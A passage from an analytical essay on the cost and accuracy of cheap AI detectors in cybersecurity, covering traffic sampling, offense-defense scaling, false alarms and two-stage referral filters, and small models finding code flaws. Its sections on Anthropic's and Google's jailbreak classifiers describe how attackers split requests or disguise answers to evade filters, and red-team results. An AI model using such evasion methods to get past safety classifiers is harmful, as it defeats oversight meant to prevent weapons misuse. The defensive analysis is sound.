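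Papastergiou and colleagues counted alerts rather than attacks, and a single infection can set off hundreds of alerts. Counting attacks would favor XNET, because the 12 alerts it lost came from four of the recordings, and all four still set off other alerts. An analyst would therefore have had some warning of each infection.

Ten of the 12 lost alerts came from traffic to very popular destinations, including addresses associated with Telegram and GitHub, and XNET kept none of the alerts in that category. An attacker who knows the sampling rules could get around XNET by sending everything through such a service. Papastergiou and colleagues acknowledge that malware already uses such services, and argue that software on the infected machine is better placed to catch it. They also suggest keeping all traffic to addresses already known to be malicious, which they think would have saved the missing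 alerts, but this would not help against an address nobody has reported yet.

XNET is therefore good evidence that a defender can skip most traffic with little loss in detection, as long as attackers don't adapt to what it skips. It also suggests that detectors that need little compute could help choose which events to examine more closely, even if they can't recognize attacks themselves.

### When both sides spend more

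Cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders do more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. In these models, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model concerns the search for unknown software flaws. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, while the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed:

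$$\text{usable flaws} = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender always put in equal effort. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average, because the two sides seldom find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number then falls to 9 when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100.

Invasions follow the same pattern. Small armies leave gaps in a front line, and the attacker can concentrate on one of them. As armies grow, they eventually fill the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so it might have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

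They list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is almost impossible to get through.
- With enough money, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less money, some points are left exposed, and the attacker can exploit them.
- The attacker's overall success depends on success at individual points.

Weak detectors fail the first condition. A detector with 40% recall can cover every point and still let through 60% of the attacks at each. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main exception, missile defense, shows what can happen when a defense always leaks. If a ship faces *A* missiles and fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a chance *h* of destroying its target, then

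$$\text{missiles that get through} = A(1-h)^{D/A}$$

If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 40% chance of hitting, on average 6 of 10 missiles get through, or 600 of 1,000. Doubling the forces on both sides therefore doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could avoid this by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

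Destroying one missile doesn't stop the next. Cheap detectors avoid this problem only if catching one probe stops the ones that would have followed. An attacker with unlimited free identities can keep probing after each one is caught, much as a navy with unlimited missiles can keep firing. The defender's best response is then to raise recall or put several detectors with different weaknesses at each point. Five independent detectors with 40% recall each would together miss about 8% of attacks.

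Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for software flaws assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because it will already have repaired more of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of better tools ambiguous for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders as sometimes unpredictable.

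*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the more practical objection that the result matters only if companies invest in defense. If only attackers spend more, they gain an advantage. A small online shop that has never bought a detector does not benefit from cheaper detectors unless its web host or payment provider installs one for it.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) offers some evidence on how much extra spending helps attackers and defenders. It tested AI agents on the Cybench hacking exercises and on 31 questions about recorded intrusions, which the agents had to answer by searching a company's logs. It compared their scores at a limit of 80 cents per task with those at the full budget, usually $2.10. With the full budget, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on the hacking exercises and 2.6 on the investigations. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained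 10.3 points on hacking and nothing on the investigations. GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations (6.9 points) than on hacking (2.6).

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps offense more predictably than defense. The evidence is thin, since one of the three models showed the opposite and, for a fourth, the limit on the hacking exercises was too low to tell. The defensive questions are also old and public. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50% on them without seeing any logs, so there was less room for extra spending to help.

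### Comparing the bills

The defender pays to examine every event, and nearly all of them are harmless. The attacker pays only for probes. The defender's bill is the smaller of the two when

$$\frac{\text{events examined}}{\text{probes}} < \frac{\text{cost of a probe}}{\text{cost of a decision}}$$

Published costs for AI-run attacks vary widely because they measure different things. Researchers estimated that the campaign against online shops cost about $5,000 in total, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each one breached. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) projects that an AI-run test attack on a large corporate network would cost $560 to $900, extrapolating from a smaller test network.

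Kassianik and colleagues report that most models cost between $1 and $4 for each hacking exercise they solved, but the true cost is probably about a third of that. The researchers ran every exercise three times and seem to have divided the cost of all three runs by the number of exercises solved in one run. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 would have averaged $2.43 per exercise, which is more than the $2.10 limit. The exercises were self-contained puzzles, so the cost of solving them is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a real company.

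The next table shows how many events a defender could examine for the price of one attack, based on the prices per million decisions in the earlier cost comparison. A whole attack counts as one probe.

| Attack | Support vector machine ($0.17) | Specialist with 2 billion parameters ($13.54) | Cheap general model ($400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One online shop, about $4 | 25 million | 310,000 | 10,000 |
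| A large corporate network, about $730 | 4.3 billion | 54 million | 1.8 million |

Suppose a large company has 10,000 computers, and each produces 10,000 events a day. Examining every event for a year would cost about $6,200 with the support vector machine, $494,000 with the specialist and $14.6 million with the cheap general model. At $730 per attack, attackers would spend as much as the company if they launched about 9 attacks a year against the support vector machine, 680 against the specialist or 20,000 against the general model. Most companies therefore probably spend more than their attackers do, unless their detector is extremely cheap.

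Cross (2026) argues in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* that attackers pay a small, predictable amount per attempt, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Cross also argues that failed attempts are now so cheap that defenders can't deter attackers by making failure more expensive.

How far that is true depends on what a failure costs the attacker:

$$\text{cost per break-in} = \frac{\text{cost of a probe} + d \times \text{cost of a lost identity}}{s(1-d)}$$

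If each shop in the campaign counts as one probe, a probe cost about $4 and one in twelve succeeded, which gives the $50 per break-in. If every shop had a 40% chance of catching the attack but the attacker could get a new identity for free, the cost per break-in would rise only to $83. If every catch also cost the attacker $100, perhaps in closed accounts and abandoned servers, the cost per break-in would rise to about $880. Cross is right that failure alone deters nobody at these prices, but defenders can still make each failure expensive.

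Nor does a defender need the smaller bill. A detector is worth buying if

$$\text{yearly bill} < \text{attackers per year} \times \text{reduction in } P \times \text{loss from a break-in}$$

Hughes gives $4.53 million as the average cost of a data breach in the UK. If the large company faces one determined attacker a year, switching from the strong detector on 5% of points to the weak one on all of them cuts the chance of a break-in by 16 percentage points, which is worth about $725,000. That would justify the specialist's $494,000 bill, even though the bill is nearly 700 times what the attacker spends, but not the $14.6 million for the general model.

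For a small online shop that would lose $20,000 in a break-in, the same reduction is worth only $3,200 a year. At a million events a day, the support vector machine would cost $62 a year and the specialist about $4,900, so only the cheapest detector would pay for itself.

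## False alarms and referral to a larger model

The fourth premise is that a detector's alarms are accurate enough to act on. That depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Let *a* be the share of examined events that are attacks, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ar}{ar + (1-a)f}$$

The share of alarms that are real attacks is the number of attacks that raise an alarm divided by the number of all events, attacks or harmless, that raise one.

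Suppose a detector examines one billion events in a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it raises 900 true alarms and about a million false ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, a precision of 0.09%. Perfect recall would add only 100 true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall about 1,100-fold, to just under one in a million.

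The detector catches nine attacks in ten and correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, which makes it sound much better than that. People who hear such figures tend to assume that most alarms are real because they forget how rare attacks are. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, and the base rate here is *a*. In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection, using the example of a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, more than recall, limits what an intrusion detector can achieve.

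Wider coverage multiplies false alarms, and it will probably lower precision too, because defenders tend to put their first detectors where attacks are most likely. If the riskiest tenth of events contains half the attacks, a detector covering that tenth gives 450 true alarms and 100,000 false ones. Extending it to the other nine-tenths adds 450 true alarms and 900,000 false ones.

Reviewing a million false alarms a day at a minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or the work of about 2,100 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost $1 million a day. Grouping related alarms would help, since one faulty program can set off thousands.

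### Asking for a second opinion

The usual remedy is referral. A cheap detector examines everything and passes the events it flags to a slower, more accurate model, which decides whether to raise an alarm. Cloudflare's script detector works this way, and Brain-on-Switch and FENIX use variants of it for network traffic. If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per event, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first stage refers a share *q* of events, then

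$$\text{cost per event} = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In the example, the first stage refers about a million events, or 0.1% of the total. At one cent per decision, a general model would cost $10 million a day to run on every event, but only about $10,000 to run on the referrals. The first stage adds $170 if it is the support vector machine from the earlier cost comparison, or $13,540 if it is the 2-billion-parameter specialist, which is more than the general model costs for the referrals.

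An attack now raises an alarm only if both stages flag it, so

$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_2$$

where *r*<sub>2</sub> is the second stage's recall on the attacks that reach it. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. The table assumes that the second stage has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| | Cost of models per day | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
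| Support vector machine alone | $170 | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| General model on every event | $10 million | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Referral | $10,200 | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

Referral misses 45 attacks that the first stage had caught, but it reduces the analysts' work from 17,000 hours to 31. On its own, the general model is hardly more precise than the support vector machine. The improvement comes from requiring both models to flag an event, since each clears 99.9% of the harmless events it receives.

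Because a referral is cheaper than an alarm, the defender can also lower the first stage's threshold so that it refers more events to the general model. Suppose this raises the first stage's recall to 97% and its false-positive rate to 1%. The general model then reviews ten million events for $100,000. The system catches about 66 more attacks a day and raises 9,000 more false alarms.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

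The second stage's false-positive rate has to be its rate on referred events, which are harder than average. A harmless event in the queue has already fooled one detector, perhaps because an administrator ran an unusual script that looks just like an intruder's. If the same features mislead the second model, most of the benefit disappears:

| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second stage repeats | False alarms per day | Precision |
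|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

The first row is probably too optimistic for many tasks. At Cloudflare, the general model also flagged roughly a third of the first stage's false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested how well Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash recognizes prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks. A first stage would mostly refer prompts like these security questions. At a 14% rate, the example would end with about 140,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

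In this design, overall recall is higher when the two stages miss the same attacks than when they miss different ones. The first stage misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks, and the second stage cannot recover them because it never receives them. Suppose the second stage would miss 50 of the 1,000 if it received them all. If those 50 are among the 100 that the first stage missed, the second stage catches everything it receives and overall recall is 90%. If they are all among the other 900, recall is 85%.

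Many systems instead refer the events that the first stage is unsure about, including some that it would otherwise have let through. The second stage can then catch attacks that the first would have missed, unless it makes the same mistake. Mayoral-Vilches trained a specialist security model that works this way, using the same parameters for both stages. In its fast mode, the model reads an event and gives a probability for each possible answer without generating any tokens. If the probabilities are too close, its slow mode generates an explanation and a verdict.

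Mayoral-Vilches tested both modes on 251 samples of Java code, some with security flaws. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of harmless cases that the model correctly passes.

| | Balanced accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 84.1% | 111 milliseconds |
| Slow mode | 88.8% | 616 milliseconds |
| Fast mode, referring 36% of cases | 90.2% | 335 milliseconds |

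The gain over the slow mode is within the margin of error, but the combination took little more than half as long. The fast mode alone was right on 20 samples, the slow mode alone was right on 33, and both were wrong on eight. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on four or five. Those numbers are small, but some shared mistakes would be unsurprising in two modes with the same parameters.

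### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic has tested referral on a system that protects its Claude models from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. Attackers got around it by breaking up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked clearly harmful on its own. A single classifier that reads both together was harder to evade, but it cost 50% more to run.

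To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one costs about a third as much per exchange and refers about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches the reported share. A system that referred nothing to the larger model would still cost 0.33, so further savings have to come mainly from a cheaper first stage.

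The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Newer models and more efficient software had already made the large classifier three times cheaper, so referral cut the cost by a further factor of just under two.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to look for methods that worked across eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious weakness when one method got detailed answers to more than five. Testers found five such weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system and two in 226,000 queries to the single classifier, which is almost exactly the same rate. With counts this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Outside the paid program, experts with automated tools found methods that worked on all the questions, though with considerable effort.

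### Activation probes

An activation probe needs much less compute as a first stage because it reuses computation that another model has already done. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces thousands of activations, which together represent information about the token in its context. The word "bank", for example, produces different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Developers can record the activations from many conversations, label each conversation as harmful or harmless, and train the probe, a small classifier, to tell them apart.

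The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation *x<sub>i</sub>* by a learned weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For example, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and a constant of −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62%. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations or more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

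That price excludes the large model itself. A probe is almost free for a chatbot company, which has to run the language model anyway, but a defender inspecting packets or files would first have to pay for a language model to read them. Probes therefore strengthen the case for cheap detectors much more in AI services than in the rest of computer security.

Anthropic's probe scores each token as Claude writes, so it can stop a reply partway through. This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may start innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the innocent opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the places where that average was highest. Those places are likely to contain the harmful material in a harmful exchange, and in a harmless one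 they are where the probe comes closest to a false alarm. Fewer jailbreaks got through with both changes than with either one alone.

In the production version, the probe checks every exchange and refers about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's, so overall recall isn't the product of the two stages' recalls. The table compares all four systems, with the earliest system's cost set to 100.

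| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version costs about 40 times less than the single classifier, and testers found the fewest weaknesses per query in it. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Its refusal rate was 0.05% in a month-long trial on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe referred.

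At that rate, a billion exchanges would still produce 500,000 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the refused exchanges were real attempts to misuse Claude, but if such attempts are very rare, most refusals are false alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate in a chatbot than in the work of a team of analysts, because each one leaves a question unanswered.

The probe and the separate classifier also made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining them on the same attempts they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights worked almost as well. They measured this only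 on attacks, so the two stages might still wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Their system accepts a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to a general model if the score is in between.

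The next table compares the probe they chose with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each working alone. Lower numbers are better.

| Type of prompt | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
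| Attack requests that develop over a conversation | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attack requests that an AI has rewritten as stories | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe costs over 10,000 times less than the general model, and the two have different strengths, so referral should be useful. When the probe referred 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. With fewer referrals, it still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that referral saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

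In their error score, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. But the score compares error rates rather than numbers of events. In the billion-event example, one percentage point of false positives is 10 million alarms, and ten percentage points of recall is 100 attacks. A defender using this weighting would therefore accept 100,000 false alarms to catch one more attack.

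The base-rate problem also occurs within a single very long prompt, where an attack can be a tiny share of the text. The long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, but most of the probes were trained only on short ones. A simple linear probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks in the long prompts, because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt and barely affects the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but increases false alarms, since any of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt can score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The chosen probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which reduced false alarms on long prompts to 1.2%.

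Google now uses probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Referring uncertain cases works only if the first stage's scores reliably indicate which of its answers might be wrong. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events it scores at 80% are attacks. Mayoral-Vilches checked calibration on a simpler task, recognizing whether a chatbot's reply was a refusal. Across 600 replies, the fast mode was right 94.8% of the time. If it referred the 15% of replies it scored between 30% and 70%, it would be right on about 99.6% of the rest.

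The same model was much less useful for recognizing documents that contained hidden instructions for an AI agent. It nearly always scored these documents above harmless ones, but most of the scores were low, so a threshold of 50% caught only 21 of 165. A threshold of 20% would have caught 88, with no false alarms on the 70 harmless documents in the test. A defender therefore needs labelled examples from the actual task to decide which scores should lead to referral to a larger model.

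Majhi and colleagues found a worse failure in GuardChain, their three-stage filter for jailbreaks. The first stage is a list of suspicious patterns, the second is a model made of many decision trees, and the third is the 130-million-parameter neural network from the earlier cost comparison. GuardChain refers a prompt to the network only if the trees estimate the chance of an attack at between 35% and 65%.

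GuardChain referred only 1.9% of prompts similar to its training data to the network. Referral barely changed its F1 score, which was 0.909 without the network and 0.911 with it. The trees alone scored 0.968, so the additional stages didn't help on familiar attacks.

Majhi and colleagues then trained the lightweight classifiers on four collections of prompts and tested them on five others, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The two lightweight stages missed 2,307 attacks, or 72%. GuardChain referred about 20% of the prompts to the network, which caught 397 of the missed attacks. The whole system caught only 40% of attacks, mainly because GuardChain never referred most of the ones the lightweight stages missed. The trees had classified those as harmless with high confidence. They classify a prompt largely by its words and word fragments, so an attack containing none of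 those they learned to associate with jailbreaks can appear harmless.

Widening the range of referred scores helps somewhat. GuardChain's F1 score on the unfamiliar attacks was 0.573 with the wider range, compared with 0.478 when it referred only scores between 45% and 55%. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would be much less effective when attacks are rare. In the billion-event example, $10,000 would pay for a second check of a million events that the first stage had passed, and that sample would contain an average of 0.1 missed attacks. Referring events that look unfamiliar may work better. Majhi and colleagues suggest something similar for disguised prompts, where the filter would refer more of those containing many fragments that the first stage has never seen.

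The neural network did far better on the unfamiliar collections when it judged every prompt itself, with 97.5% recall and 98.7% precision. But its training data may have included prompts from those collections, which would make the test much easier. A larger model that Majhi and colleagues tested scored 0.795 when trained without those collections and 0.997 when trained with them.

The 98.7% precision also illustrates Axelsson's point. The network wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, but its precision was still high because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. With the same error rates on the billion-event day, it would raise 975 true alarms and 420 million false ones. The real false-alarm rate could be far lower, since a hundred prompts from a single collection are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but the reported precision is not evidence that it is.

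Majhi and colleagues put the cost of GuardChain on these prompts at $3.58 per million, compared with $6.80 for running the network on everything. Their figure seems to charge each prompt only for the last stage it reached. Referred prompts go through the trees as well, so the cost should be

$$\$2.77 + 0.203 \times \$6.80 = \$4.15$$

which reduces the saving from 47% to 39%.

### Second opinions that didn't help

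Referral can make results worse if the second model is less accurate than the first. In Mayoral-Vilches's test on chatbot refusals, the slow mode was right only about 77% of the time and missed about half of the refusals. Sending it the uncertain cases reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 82.3%. A slower model that writes more is not always more accurate, so a defender has to compare both stages on the same task before combining them.

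A first stage can also discard evidence a later stage would need. Mayoral-Vilches gave the specialist 1.59 million security alerts and a budget for reviewing a quarter of them. The fast mode kept 6.0% of the groups of alerts that belonged to known attacks, and adding the slow mode reduced this to 5.7%. Ranking the groups by number of alerts, without a model, kept 42.4%.

Phishing emails show how a good test score can hide a bad false-positive rate. On 1,000 test emails, the fast mode reached 92.5% balanced accuracy by combining its answers to six narrower questions. It referred eight emails, which raised the score to 92.9%. A simple check of domains and web hosts, with no neural network, scored 91.8%. The two methods look almost equal, but they make very different kinds of errors:

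| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if one email in 1,000 is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with referral | 92.6% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Simple check | 83.8% | 0.2% | 30% |

The simple check's false-positive rate is based on one or two emails in the test, so its true precision could be well below 30%. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, its alarms would be about six times as likely to be real as the specialist's.

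## Finding flaws in source code before attackers do

A scan of source code only has to finish before the software ships, so cost and accuracy matter much more than speed. Researchers have also tested small and large models on the same flaws, which makes the two easier to compare on this task than on most others.

Fort breaks the work into stages, and a model can be good at one stage and poor at another. Scanning picks out the parts of a project that deserve a close look, since a large project can have hundreds of thousands of files. Detection identifies what is wrong with a given piece of code. Triage separates false alarms from real flaws and rates how serious the real ones are, and patching repairs them. Attackers build an exploit instead of patching.

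### Eight models and one function

The FreeBSD flaw that Fort used had been in the operating system for 17 years when Mythos Preview found it. A function that checks the sender of a network request set aside 128 bytes of memory, filled 32 with a header and copied the sender's credentials into the other 96. The credentials could be up to 400 bytes long, and the function never checked that they fit. An attacker could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of that memory and take over the machine.

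In April 2026, Fort gave eight inexpensive models this function on its own and told them that the length of the credentials came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

When six of the models examined the repaired function three times each, 12 of the 18 runs ended in a false alarm, and only gpt-oss-120b never raised one. The models usually argued that an attacker could bypass the new limit by sending a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative. Three models flagged both the flawed and the repaired version every time, so their success on the flawed version is weaker evidence that they recognized the flaw, although they did work out roughly how many bytes were left.

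The models did much worse on a subtler flaw, a 27-year-old bug in the related system OpenBSD that depended on a counter passing its highest value and starting again. Even with a hint to consider this, only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole attack. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. On a third test, a harmless Java exercise written to look dangerous, gpt-oss-20b was right, but gpt-oss-120b and most of the larger Anthropic and OpenAI models that Fort tried were wrong.

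Fort concluded that no single model is best at security and that defenders should spend their money on scanning more code. He guessed that Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens, 125 times the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, so the same budget would let the small model read 125 times as much code. However, Anthropic has Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, so the expensive model can start with the highest-rated files.

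### From one function to a whole kernel

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by isolating the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests that objection on five models, including three leading general ones. Each model searched for the FreeBSD flaw eight times in the whole file and eight times in the function alone. With the whole file, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding, in two of its eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different flaw. With the function alone, the three leading models identified the flaw in all 24 runs.

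The whole-file test was still far easier than searching an operating system, since the models were told which file to read. However, Semgrep used a very simple prompt. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, also reports that models did better when a rule-based tool first pointed them to suspicious places.

Fort's *System Over Model* had answered the same objection three days earlier with nano-analyzer, a program that runs a cheap model over every file in a project. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outsiders can send it data. In a second request, it looks for flaws, using a prompt with examples of common memory errors. It then reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and decides in a final request whether to keep it.

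Fort tried nano-analyzer on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B, had also taken the earlier test, so their results show roughly what the extra steps did:

| | Function alone, one request | Whole file, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw before the repair | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Raised no false alarm about it after the repair | 5 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

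The models now recognized the repair much more often but missed the flaw in a third of runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test, so Semgrep's prompt probably explains part of the poor whole-file result. Fort had the advantage of knowing which kind of flaw to look for.

Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Together with a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on known flaws, this cost less than $100, or under a third of a cent per FreeBSD file. Hundreds of findings remained after the model's own reviews. Fort checked the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one of them, and the security team began investigating another, a memory error that Fort says is about 26 years old.

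A cheap model found real, unknown flaws without being told where to look, which answers the strongest version of the objection. But this result doesn't show how many flaws the model missed. Fort acknowledges that nano-analyzer reliably found only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that Aisle's full system had discovered. He did not report retesting the OpenBSD flaw or say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real.

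clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test in which a security researcher ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidate flaws and kept 30 after review. The researcher read all 30 and found one real defect, which could make the system lock up. The known flaw was not on the list because Gemma had hallucinated a length check that the code didn't contain.

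That miss was bad luck, since Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. With gpt-oss-20b, the finding passed review in 11 of 14 repeats. The false alarms were more persistent, so the researcher added a step in which the same model had to trace how an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to five. When the researcher fed in the known flaw, the step kept it in all five trials. The post doesn't report whether the lock-up bug stayed on the list. The whole project cost about $12.

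### Newer models and repeated searches

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that Aisle has since run with newer models. It collects 95 published flaws that Aisle's system had found in eight open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. Ten inexpensive general models each searched the relevant files four times. To get credit, a model had to identify the same code, cause, method of attack and consequence as the published report.

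GPT-5.6 luna did best, finding 65 of the 95 flaws. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and much networking software. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C is often in code outside the file the model is reading. If so, a scanner that judges each file separately would be poorly suited to C.

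On average, a single search found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four searches. Using several models worked better than running one repeatedly. Twelve searches split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four searches by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. This supports searching with many inexpensive models, provided they aren't all the same model.

The result of 65 out of 95 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all flaws that a cheap model would find. Aisle built the test from its own discoveries, which favors flaws that AI can find, and every task included the right file. The study included no clean code, so it can't give a false-positive rate, and no leading model searched for the flaws. The results show that inexpensive models can find many real flaws when given the right file, but they don't show how far these models trail the best ones.

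Field results are mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Aisle reports that its full system, which combines several models, found multiple critical flaws in FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had missed. Neither comparison controls for time, money or human help.

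### How Cisco trained Antares

Cisco's Antares models are specialists, unlike the general models discussed so far. Vijay and colleagues built them from small IBM language models that initially scored almost zero at naming the files that contain a given type of weakness.

Training began with an imitation stage. About 72% of the examples taught security reasoning, 13% general research and 15% how to search code with typed commands. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning for the first two groups, so this stage was a form of distillation.

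The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its more successful behavior more likely. Antares searched each vulnerable project several times, and a program scored every attempt, mainly by comparing the files it named with the correct ones. In the usual version of this method, each attempt's score *r* becomes an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{average } r \text{ for the group}}{\text{standard deviation of } r \text{ in the group}}$$

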